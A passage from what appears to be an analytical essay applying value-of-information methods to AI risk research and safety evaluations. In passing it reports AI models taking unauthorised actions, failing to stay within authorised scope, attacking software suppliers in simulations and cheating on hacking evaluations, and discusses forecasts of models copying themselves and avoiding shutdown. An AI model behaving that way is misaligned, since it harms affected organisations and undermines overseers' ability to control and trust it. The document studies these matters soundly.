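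An omission can also make research look less valuable than it is. A developer who has left out the main danger may put the total risk near zero and see no reason to investigate. Barrett accepts that no one could model all the ways catastrophes interact, and that nobody knows how much damage civilization could survive. Adding an allowance for "other dangers" is better than assuming zero, but its size is also a guess. If the allowance alone is above the threshold, no study of the known dangers can justify open release.

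### Experts who disagree about the prior

Suppose one expert tells the developer that the chance of danger is 2% and another says 30%. The developer might average them.

| Source of prior | Chance of danger | Best action now | EVPI | EVSI of stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2% | Open | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Second expert | 30% | Restrict | 28.0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 16% | Restrict | 33.6 | 18.7 |

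If the test costs 10, neither expert would buy it, but a developer who averages their probabilities would find it well worth buying. Each expert is fairly sure what to do, and averaging their probabilities removes that confidence. The average is the right prior if the developer has no idea which expert to believe. If the developer has reason to trust one more, weighting them equally can lead it to pay for a test it does not need.

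Track records could help with that choice. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, superforecasters' median prediction was that 16% of novices with AI would finish the laboratory tasks. Virologists' median prediction was 40%, and the actual figure was 5.2%. This is one noisy result, but it gives some reason not to rely on specialists alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, also warns that its experts have no forecasting record and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

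Answers in the laboratory survey were much closer together after people saw the trial result and one another's forecasts. Some of that agreement may come from people copying each other, which would reduce disagreement without anyone learning more about the risk.

### Calculating anyway

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then find exactly where they disagree, which they can't do with a verdict such as "high risk". The dispute over hacking puzzles supports this. It emerged because people had to give a probability, and it suggested a specific kind of study.

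Numbers are also hard to avoid when an action reduces one risk and increases another. GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction* gives the example of nuclear power, which could slow climate change but help nuclear weapons spread. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) includes the launch of advanced AI among the decisions for which quantification matters.

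A ranking of studies may be right even if their estimated values are wrong, because changing the loss doesn't change the order when every study's value is proportional to that same loss. But the values often aren't proportional to it. In the table of priors and losses, investigating a model with a 20% chance of danger is worth more than investigating one with a 1% chance if the loss is 300, but less if the loss is 30,000. An analyst should therefore recalculate the ranking with different losses and priors before relying on it.

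One argument against doing the calculation is that a developer can choose inputs that favour release, including the panel of experts and the list of dangers. The work also takes time that could go elsewhere. GCRI admits that people concerned about catastrophic risk, itself included, often spend too much time on analysis and too little talking to decision-makers, and it notes that a value of information analysis adds another layer of complexity.

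GCRI suggests starting with a small analysis and continuing only if it proves useful. For a release decision, that could mean calculating the threshold first. If every plausible prior is on the same side of the threshold, and no available test could move any of them across it, the developer can stop there. If the priors fall on both sides, the developer knows which disagreement to examine, even if it can't reliably estimate the value of resolving it.

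## Which research questions would most change views or plans on AI risk?

Experts who disagree about AI risk can often say which findings would change their minds, and a funder could use their answers to choose research. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in two studies about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. It measured how much the answer to each question would change people's beliefs, which can differ from how much the answer would improve anyone's decisions. The two measures can rank the same questions in opposite orders.

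### Asking experts for warning signs

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the team defined as a world population below 5,000. They then named events that would greatly raise their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 or 2050. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a probability on each branch. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

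Staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions. Eight forecasters, whom the team calls superforecasters, rated all 75, spending about a minute on each. The team chose a short list using these ratings and others from colleagues who stood in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each short-listed question, and 11 experts rated three or six questions each.

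### How the measure works

For each question, the forecaster gives P(U), the current probability of extinction; P(c), the probability that the event will happen; and P(U|c), the probability of extinction if it does. These determine the probability of extinction if the event does not happen, because the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, have to average to the current one.

The size of a change from an old probability p to a new one q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

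KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

A question's score is the average divergence over its two answers:

P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

The most informative question possible would settle whether extinction will happen. If P(U) = p, that question would score −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). McCaslin and colleagues report each question's score as a percentage of this maximum.

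One question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would stop a substantial number of people from using their money, voting, moving freely, going online, or getting certain housing or jobs. One superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance. They would raise their estimated chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't.

| Answer | Probability | New estimate of extinction | Divergence | Probability × divergence |
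|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.005 | 10% | 0.367 | 0.00183 |
| No | 0.995 | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

The question scores 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum of 0.00791. It scores so well because this forecaster thinks half of the extinction risk lies in worlds where the event happens (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, out of 0.001).

McCaslin and colleagues call the score "value of information", although it includes no actions or payoffs. It equals the EVSI when the only decision is what probability to report and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The maximum score is then the EVPI. This is like the earlier case in which an analyst only reports an estimate and is penalized by the squared error.

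### The top-rated questions

The table gives the average percentage of the maximum for some of the highest-rated questions. The last one came from a forecasting website.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does not reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems restrict many people's money, votes or movement | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
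| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible soon and at low cost | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high, and safety is difficult and neglected | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
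| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and an aligned system is one that reliably does what people intend. When asked to suppose that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070, experts on average raised their estimates of the chance of extinction, while superforecasters lowered theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters assumed a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

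These rankings are fragile. Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between two questions within a group was statistically significant. Most of the 3.6% score comes from the one superforecaster whose answer is worked through above, since the other seven averaged about 0.5%. One person's strong opinion also raised the top score of 6.3%.

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions with later deadlines, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

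This comparison favours the interviews because the team chose most of its questions from a list of 75 partly for the high ratings the same superforecasters had given them in a quick review, but chose the website questions for their popularity. As a check, the team also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half of the quick ratings. Superforecasters again rated both poorly, but experts ranked one of them, about AI systems buying things on their own, second among the questions for 2030. By relying on the quick ratings, the team may have discarded other questions that experts would have found useful.

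The results still give some reason not to choose research topics by popularity. The superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about extinction from whether AI would make films or how well language models would play chess. But interviewing experts and writing precise questions take a lot of work, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

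### Can the two sides find a question that would bring them together?

In an earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

Some readers thought the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change their views.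 Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The team turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

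Such small changes in belief may be normal. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Measuring disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far each question would narrow the gap between two people. If their probabilities are a and b, their disagreement is

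D(a, b) = (a − b) × {ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[b/(1 − b)]}

The analyst measures two people's disagreement by adding together what each would gain, in expected log score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. The analyst then calculates the disagreement that would remain after each answer, averages the two amounts using a compromise probability for the event as the weight, and subtracts that average from the current disagreement. The compromise probability comes from the geometric mean of the two people's odds.

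Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. They agree that it would be 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, but Alice gives this growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Without the growth, their estimates would be about 0.1% and 0.7%. Their disagreement is now 1.63. It would fall to zero if the growth happened and to about 0.012 if it did not, so learning whether it happens would remove over 99% of the disagreement.

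Even the best of the real questions was expected to narrow the gap for the median pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. That question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory.

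The median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance, but said that if it happened, their estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would be somewhat less worried if it did not happen. It was one of the top five questions resolving by 2030 for both groups, measured by the percentage of the maximum. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. That is a good reason to test for them, although the 5% figure suggests that no single result would come close to ending the dispute.

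Each side's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted other superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five named alignment researchers. A funder can't do much with this result because it doesn't show what evidence would persuade those people. Six other questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed.

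The choice of scale also affects these scores. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence is about 0.0004 for the first change and 0.0034 for the second. The first scores higher only after each divergence is divided by the maximum for its starting probability, which gives 4.9% for the first and 0.8% for the second.

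Some of the answers also look unstable. One question was about two incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the longer one, which was below the group's starting estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the lower figure mostly to the possibility that a disaster would make leaders take the risk more seriously. The two versions may have had somewhat different wording, but the same evidence can plausibly raise or lower a person's estimate, depending on how they expect society to respond.

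### Have people changed their minds as they predicted?

It is too early to check most of the predictions, since the questions generally run until 2030 or later. Counting early results could also mislead, because the first answers will mostly be "yes". A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be answered "yes" at any time, but usually can't be answered "no" until the deadline.

In the earlier tournament, superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but the medal question was not one of the cruxes in the later collaboration, so the result doesn't test whether people update as they said they would.

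People can also change their minds before any of the listed events happens. When McCaslin and colleagues surveyed seven of their superforecasters again in early 2024, one had raised their estimated probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%, another had gone from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five had not changed their estimates. McCaslin and colleagues thought that recent events might explain the changes, or that working through combinations of scenarios might have caused them, in which case the exercise would have changed the beliefs it was meant to measure.

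Disputes about wording could complicate the check in 2030. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one criterion would be much harder than the others for a frontier model built for specialised hardware to meet, because the task would take a team of human engineers.

### When a belief changes but the decision does not

The two teams of investigators in the release example show how the two kinds of value can conflict. The table gives each team's score on the institute's measure and its value to the developer, whose prior probability of danger is 0.2 and decision threshold is 0.1.

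| Team | Possible probabilities of danger afterwards | Percentage of maximum change in belief | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for proof of danger | 1 or 0.11 | 37% | 0 |
| Looks for proof of safety | 0 or 0.33 | 24% | 16 |

The team that looks for danger would change the developer's beliefs more, but only the other team could change the decision. A funder using the institute's measure would therefore pay for the wrong study.

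The same problem affects questions chosen to narrow disagreement. If one adviser thinks a model has a 15% chance of being dangerous and another thinks 60%, both should advise the developer to restrict it, so resolving their dispute would not help with this decision. Similarly, one sceptic in the institute's study thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. For someone with that view, much of the argument between the two groups has no practical consequence.

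These forecasts are also hard to use for choosing policies, because participants usually estimated the risk in a world where an event had happened, including whatever else that event would reveal. For example, if a government passes strict AI laws, a forecaster may become more worried because the laws are a sign that AI has become dangerous, even if they reduce the risk. Someone deciding whether to pass the laws needs to know how the laws themselves would change the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether participants thought a particular event would be good or bad in itself.

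Belief-based measures are still useful when there is no specific decision to make, and they help find out why people disagree.

### When will advanced AI arrive?

Many people concerned about AI risk put a lot of effort into forecasting AI timelines, the dates by which AI will reach particular levels of capability. These forecasts could help a funder decide how quickly to spend its money. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled that decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and argued that funders should probably spend more than they were spending then.

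To see how valuable better timeline forecasts might be, suppose a funder gives advanced AI a 40% chance of arriving in five years and a 60% chance of taking 20. The invented numbers below are the amounts of useful safety work each spending plan would produce.

| Plan | AI in 5 years | AI in 20 years | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend quickly | 80 | 50 | 62 |
| Spend slowly | 20 | 100 | 68 |
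| Divide the money | 65 | 85 | 77 |

If the funder had to choose between spending quickly and spending slowly, it would spend slowly. Knowing the date would raise its expected payoff from 68 to 92, a gain of 35%. If it could also divide the money between the two, knowing the date would raise the payoff from 77 to 92, a gain of 19%. The gain is smaller because dividing the money does fairly well on either date.

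Real forecasting research would not reveal the exact date. Suppose a study is equally likely to lower the chance of early arrival to 0.2 or raise it to 0.6. Without the compromise plan, the study is worth 8, because the funder would switch to spending quickly if the chance rose to 0.6. With that plan available, the study is worth only 1.5, even though it changes the funder's beliefs by the same amount.

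A funder about to make a commitment it can't reverse has more reason to pay for an early forecast than a funder that can change its plan every year as AI develops.

### Which route to catastrophe should a funder block?

Barrett, whose cost-effectiveness measure for research on catastrophes appears in the previous section, also wrote *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe* (2017) with Baum. The paper models how AI might become far more capable than people by improving itself and then cause a catastrophe. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a disaster, and adds actions that could make some of those events less likely. The model provides a structure for estimating probabilities and comparing interventions.

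A simplified, invented example shows how such a model could help choose research. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will become far more capable than people. If it does, there is a 6% chance that it will cause a catastrophe because its developers gave it unsafe goals, and a separate 4% chance that criminals will use it to cause one. The total risk of catastrophe is therefore 5%. A funder can afford either a programme that would halve the risk from unsafe goals or one that would halve the risk from criminals. It would choose the first, which reduces the total risk by 1.5 percentage points rather than 1.

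Learning whether AI will become that capable would move the funder's estimate of the total risk to either zero or 10%, but it would not help the funder choose between the programmes, because both reduce risk only if it does. Now suppose the 6% figure is equally likely to be 2% or 10% in truth. Learning which is right would move the estimate of total risk only to 3% or 7%, but if the answer were 2%, the funder would switch to the programme against criminals and reduce the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 0.5. Because there is a 50% chance of that answer, the expected gain from this research is 0.25 percentage points.

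This result depends on the funder having only these two options. If it could spend the money on something unrelated to AI, learning that AI would never become so capable could be very valuable.

### From forecasts to policy

Much research on AI governance, the rules and institutions that control how people build and use AI, is meant to inform policy. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to connect its questions to policies by asking people who forecast a risk which policies would reduce it most and what those policies might cost. It would then ask policymakers whether the results were useful and use their answers to choose new questions. The institute's survey on biological risks, in which participants estimated the effect of safeguards, was closer to this approach than its work on extinction.

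Interviewers could instead begin with the policymaker's decision. They could ask an official which policy he or she would adopt today, which findings would change that choice, how likely each finding is, and how much better the new policy would then be. Multiplying each finding's probability by the improvement it would bring, then adding up the results, gives a rough value for the study.

Suppose an agency plans to require companies to report serious AI incidents. A study of how companies respond to such rules has a 10% chance of showing that inspections would be worth $50 million more than the reporting rule. The study is therefore worth $5 million to the agency, before subtracting its cost.

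## Which AI evaluations would change a safety decision?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An analyst can value an evaluation in the same way as the study of incident reporting, by starting from a decision and asking which findings would change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the practical value of testing for dangerous capabilities depends on whether the findings inform deployment decisions. A company may get an accurate result and override it because of other priorities.

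### A procedure for valuing an evaluation

Someone who wants to value an evaluation can work through these steps:

1. Name the decision, the people who will make it, and the date by which they need the result.
2. List the actions open to them, including what they would do without the evaluation.
3. Estimate each action's payoff if the model is safe and if it is dangerous, and find the decision threshold.
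4. Estimate the chance of danger today, and how likely each result would be from a dangerous model and from a safe one.
5. Calculate the chance of danger after each result, and check whether any result crosses the threshold.
6. If one does, multiply its probability by the gain from changing the action and by the chance that the decision-makers will act on it. Then subtract the cost of the evaluation.

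If no result crosses the threshold, the analyst can stop at step 5.

The people who run a safety test often don't decide how to act on the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It gets access before deployment through voluntary agreements, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The article also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. To estimate what one of the institute's tests is worth to the public, an analyst would have to predict what the developer would do after each possible result, then value those actions by their payoffs to the public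 rather than to the developer.

The list of actions should include more than "release" and "don't release". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) mentions that developers may make a model refuse certain requests from the general public, disclose bad behaviour, or postpone a release. They may also fix the problem and test again.

The accuracy figures in step 4 are the hardest to get. Evaluators have few models known to be dangerous, so they can't easily count how many a test would miss. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the test setting. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a similar concern from Anthropic, which argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may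 not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Such tests would have low sensitivity for harms that a user brings about gradually.

### Comparing three evaluations

Suppose the developer in the release example can choose among three evaluations, whose accuracies and costs are invented here. An automated question set checks whether the model has dangerous knowledge. It flags nearly all dangerous models but also most safe ones, because knowledge alone doesn't make a model dangerous. An expert red team, made up of specialists who try to make the model do something harmful, rarely flags a safe model but misses almost half of dangerous ones. A human trial, which compares novices with and without access to the model, is accurate but expensive.

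| Evaluation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 0.95 | 0.30 | 25% | 4% |
| Red team | 0.55 | 0.95 | 73% | 10.6% |
| Human trial | 0.85 | 0.90 | 68% | 4% |

The developer starts with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and would restrict it without further evidence. An evaluation can therefore help only if it could lower that chance below 10%, the threshold for open release. A clear result from either the question set or the human trial lowers it to 4%, which makes open release worth 84, a gain of 24 over the 60 from restricting. The question set clears a quarter of models and the trial clears three quarters, so their EVSIs are 6 and 18. The red team's EVSI is 0 because a clear result leaves the chance of danger just above 10%.

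The next table adds costs, and shows what happens if the prior is 5% instead.

| Evaluation | Cost | EVSI at 20% | EVSI per unit of cost at 20% | EVSI at 5% | EVSI per unit of cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Red team | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Human trial | 10 | 18 | 1.8 | 11.5 | 1.15 |

At 20%, the question set gives by far the most value per unit of cost. Ranking by this ratio suits an organisation with a fixed budget and many models to test. A developer with one model and enough money should instead compare value minus cost, which is 8 for the trial and 5.5 for the question set.

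If the developer's prior probability of danger is 5%, it would release the model openly, so it needs an evaluation that can give it a good reason not to. The red team now ranks first by both value per unit of cost and value minus cost. The question set ranks last because it flags so many safe models that a flag raises the probability of danger only to 6.7%. As with the two teams of investigators, the ranking depends on the developer's prior.

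Adding an action can also change the ranking. Suppose a flag from the red team shows the developer what to fix, and the fix costs 10 and makes the model safe to open. After a flag, the developer would then get 90 instead of 60. At a prior of 20%, the chance of a flag is 15%, so the red team is worth 0.15 × 30 = 4.5, more than twice its cost.

Whether an evaluation changes a safety decision depends on somebody having time to fix the problems it finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluation is valuable only if a repair depends on it. In the deployment it describes, findings arrived every fortnight for five months, but the company changed the production system only three times. The company may have lacked time for repairs rather than information, although it could also have made so few changes because it bundled many repairs into each one. A company that lacks time for repairs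 might do better to hire engineers than to buy more tests.

### When a clean result is not permission

Some evaluations do harm if developers misuse the results. If the developer opened every model in which the red team found nothing, it would do slightly worse than if it restricted every model. The same was true of the weaker test in the earlier example.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that when a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they may not have found the right way to use it. In one test of software security, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common kind. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

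In the release example, even an evaluation that never raises a false alarm has to catch more than 56% of dangerous models to justify open release. Barnett and Thiergart believe evaluators could in principle meet such a standard for misuse by people, if they were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. They do not think current methods can meet it for AI systems that act on their own, partly because such a system might use abilities that evaluators never found.

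The argument that evaluations can't set an upper bound on a model's abilities is convincing, but a safety decision does not always need such a bound. A developer only needs the estimated chance of danger to fall below its threshold. An imperfect test can lower the estimate enough when the threshold is 10%, though perhaps not when the possible loss is catastrophic and the threshold is therefore much lower.

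### Thresholds in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a set of rules, published by an AI developer, that says which findings call for which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. All the policies in its original 2024 review used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

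A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the developer must also decide how sure it needs to be about whether a model meets the threshold. The table shows how much this required confidence matters if the developer runs the human trial at a prior of 20%.

| Rule | Action if flagged (68%) | Action if cleared (4%) | Expected payoff before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict only if danger is at least 95% likely | Open | Open | 20 |
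| Restrict unless danger is less than 5% likely | Restrict | Open | 78 |

The trial is the same in both rows, but it is worth the full 18 under the rule that requires reassurance and nothing under the rule that requires proof of danger, because there no result can change the action. A framework that carefully defines dangerous capabilities but doesn't state who has to prove what therefore omits a rule that can determine whether a trial affects the decision.

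Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends risk management frameworks that are vague and poorly justified at first. He compares them to early versions of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it learns. He thinks critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. This is a reasonable defence of rough capability thresholds, since nobody yet knows exactly which abilities are dangerous. But revision can also make an evaluation worthless, because a developer that raises its threshold whenever a model crosses it will never act on the result.

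### Safeguards before proof of danger

Developers sometimes adopt safeguards before a threshold has clearly been crossed. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, OpenAI treated a model that could operate a computer as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It switched on the safeguards its framework required as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes frontier releases as having crossed thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and so triggered stronger protections, but OpenAI acted here without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

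The precaution changed which evaluations were worth running. Further proof that the model was dangerous could no longer trigger those safeguards, because they were already in place. A test could still affect the decision if its results were convincing enough for OpenAI to remove the safeguards, if it showed that they did not work, or if it measured whether the model had reached the next level of danger.

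OpenAI has since used the same approach for hacking. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and in September it named Astra its first Critical model. Evaluations for the Critical level could therefore still affect its decisions when more evidence for the High level could not.

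Tests of safeguards can stay valuable for a long time because developers can fix each failure that testing reveals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment. The value of this work depends on how many of the vulnerabilities the developers fixed and whether they would have found them without the institute.

### When a test reaches its ceiling

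An evaluation can also lose value when models become too good at it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In the May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR also said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

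If a test can show only that a model's time horizon is at least 16 hours, whether that result is enough for a decision depends on the threshold. It is enough for a developer who plans to tighten security for any model with a time horizon above 8 hours. If the threshold is 40 hours, the result can't show whether the model has crossed it, and the test would need longer tasks to be useful again.

A low score may also reflect the limits of the test rather than those of the model. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that giving AI agents more computing power changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. It also found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A score near a threshold is therefore weak evidence unless evaluators have checked how the model got it and how much computing power it had.

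### When a developer loosens its commitment

The procedure's final step includes the chance that the decision-makers will act. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

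A change like this lowers the value of any evaluation meant to trigger a pause. In the release example with a prior of 5%, all of the value comes from restricting a flagged model. If there is only a 40% chance that the developer would restrict it, the human trial is worth 4.6 instead of 11.5, which is less than its cost of 10. The red team is worth 3.2, which is still more than its cost of 2.

It is hard to say how much Anthropic's change lowered the chance of action. Some people may never have expected it to keep the original pledge when competitors were close. Its later conduct suggests that it still responds to evidence of danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some training to improve safety after their AI systems misbehaved in a series of incidents. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to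 ramp up safety* (2026) mentions that Anthropic held back the full release of a new model because it considered the model too dangerous for the public.

These actions show that a company may be cautious without a binding pledge. But an evaluator cannot infer from them which future result would make the company act, and so has to guess the 40% in the example. A written trigger that the company has followed before would make that guess much easier.

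### When a result stops a release

In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described a clearer case. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests therefore seem to have changed OpenAI's decision.

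The tests may still have been only part of the reason for the decision. Tech.eu reports that earlier that year, OpenAI agents took unauthorised actions against organisations, including the Australian government. OpenAI therefore had reason to worry before it tested this model, and public pressure may have made it more willing to act on a bad result.

An evaluation's value comes from all the results it might have produced, so it would also be a mistake to judge evaluations by how many releases they stop. A test that finds nothing may have been just as worth running as one that stops a release. For a developer that is already cautious, the valuable result is one that shows a restriction is unnecessary, and such results rarely make the news.

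Whether an evaluation can change a decision also depends on when the result arrives, as the AI Security Institute's work on the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows. On 28 September, the institute reported that in simulations the model attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than previous OpenAI models had. OpenAI had begun releasing the model earlier that month. If OpenAI first learned of the result on the 28th, it was too late to change the original release decision, but it could still affect who got access and which tests the next model had to pass. If OpenAI saw the result privately before release, it judged the risk acceptable.

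### A proposal that calculates the value

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) uses EVPI and EVSI to help companies choose which business uses of AI to test in a pilot, a small trial in the company's own work. Under this framework, a company first decides what the system may do during the pilot, then whether the pilot is worth paying for, and finally whether the results justify expanding it.

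The examples are invented, and none involves a catastrophic risk. This table shows four possible pilots of AI systems that handle customer refunds.

| Pilot | Cost | EVPI | EVSI | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends refunds to staff | $80,000 | $157,211 | $151,051 | Run it |
| AI pays refunds after a person approves | $140,000 | $341,766 | $335,104 | Redesign the system first |
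| AI pays refunds by itself, up to a limit | $200,000 | $88,629 | $86,105 | Don't run it |
| Same AI makes decisions that nobody carries out | $15,000 | Not given | $0 | Run it |

The pilot with human approval is worth nothing to the decision about expansion, because Srivastava's risk rules prohibit the company from expanding this system as proposed, whatever the pilot's results. The pilot looks like the best investment, with an EVSI more than twice its cost, because the calculation that produced the $335,104 leaves out those rules. An earlier version of the software recommended paying for the pilot on that basis. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it valued an evaluation for a release that its own framework already prohibited.

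The $15,000 pilot can't measure how much money the system would save, because nobody carries out the AI's decisions, so its EVSI for that question is zero. Srivastava recommends it anyway because the AI's error rate in the pilot could help determine whether a live pilot would be safe enough. The paper doesn't calculate the value of that safety information, which is the kind that matters most in decisions about AI risk.

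The EVSIs also look too high. For the three live pilots, each EVSI is at least 96% of the EVPI, which would mean that a single pilot removes almost all the uncertainty that matters. That can happen in a model where the only source of error is random variation between cases, but a real pilot might also have errors from running at an unusual time of year or with unusually careful staff. Elsewhere in the paper, an experiment with 59 planted attempts at misuse has an EVSI of about 32% of the EVPI, which is more believable for a safety test.

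Srivastava considers more carefully whether results apply to a larger system. In another invented example, an AI system handles 300 refunds a day, and the company would lose $219,000 a year to unsafe payments, less than its limit of $300,000. At 1,644 refunds a day, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year. To stay within its limit, the company would have to stop about 75% of unsafe payments, but its existing reviewers would stop only about 31%. A successful pilot at the smaller size would therefore not justify the expansion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the same problem for models that pass a test under restricted access and later get more powerful tools or different users.

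### Proposals that use the idea informally

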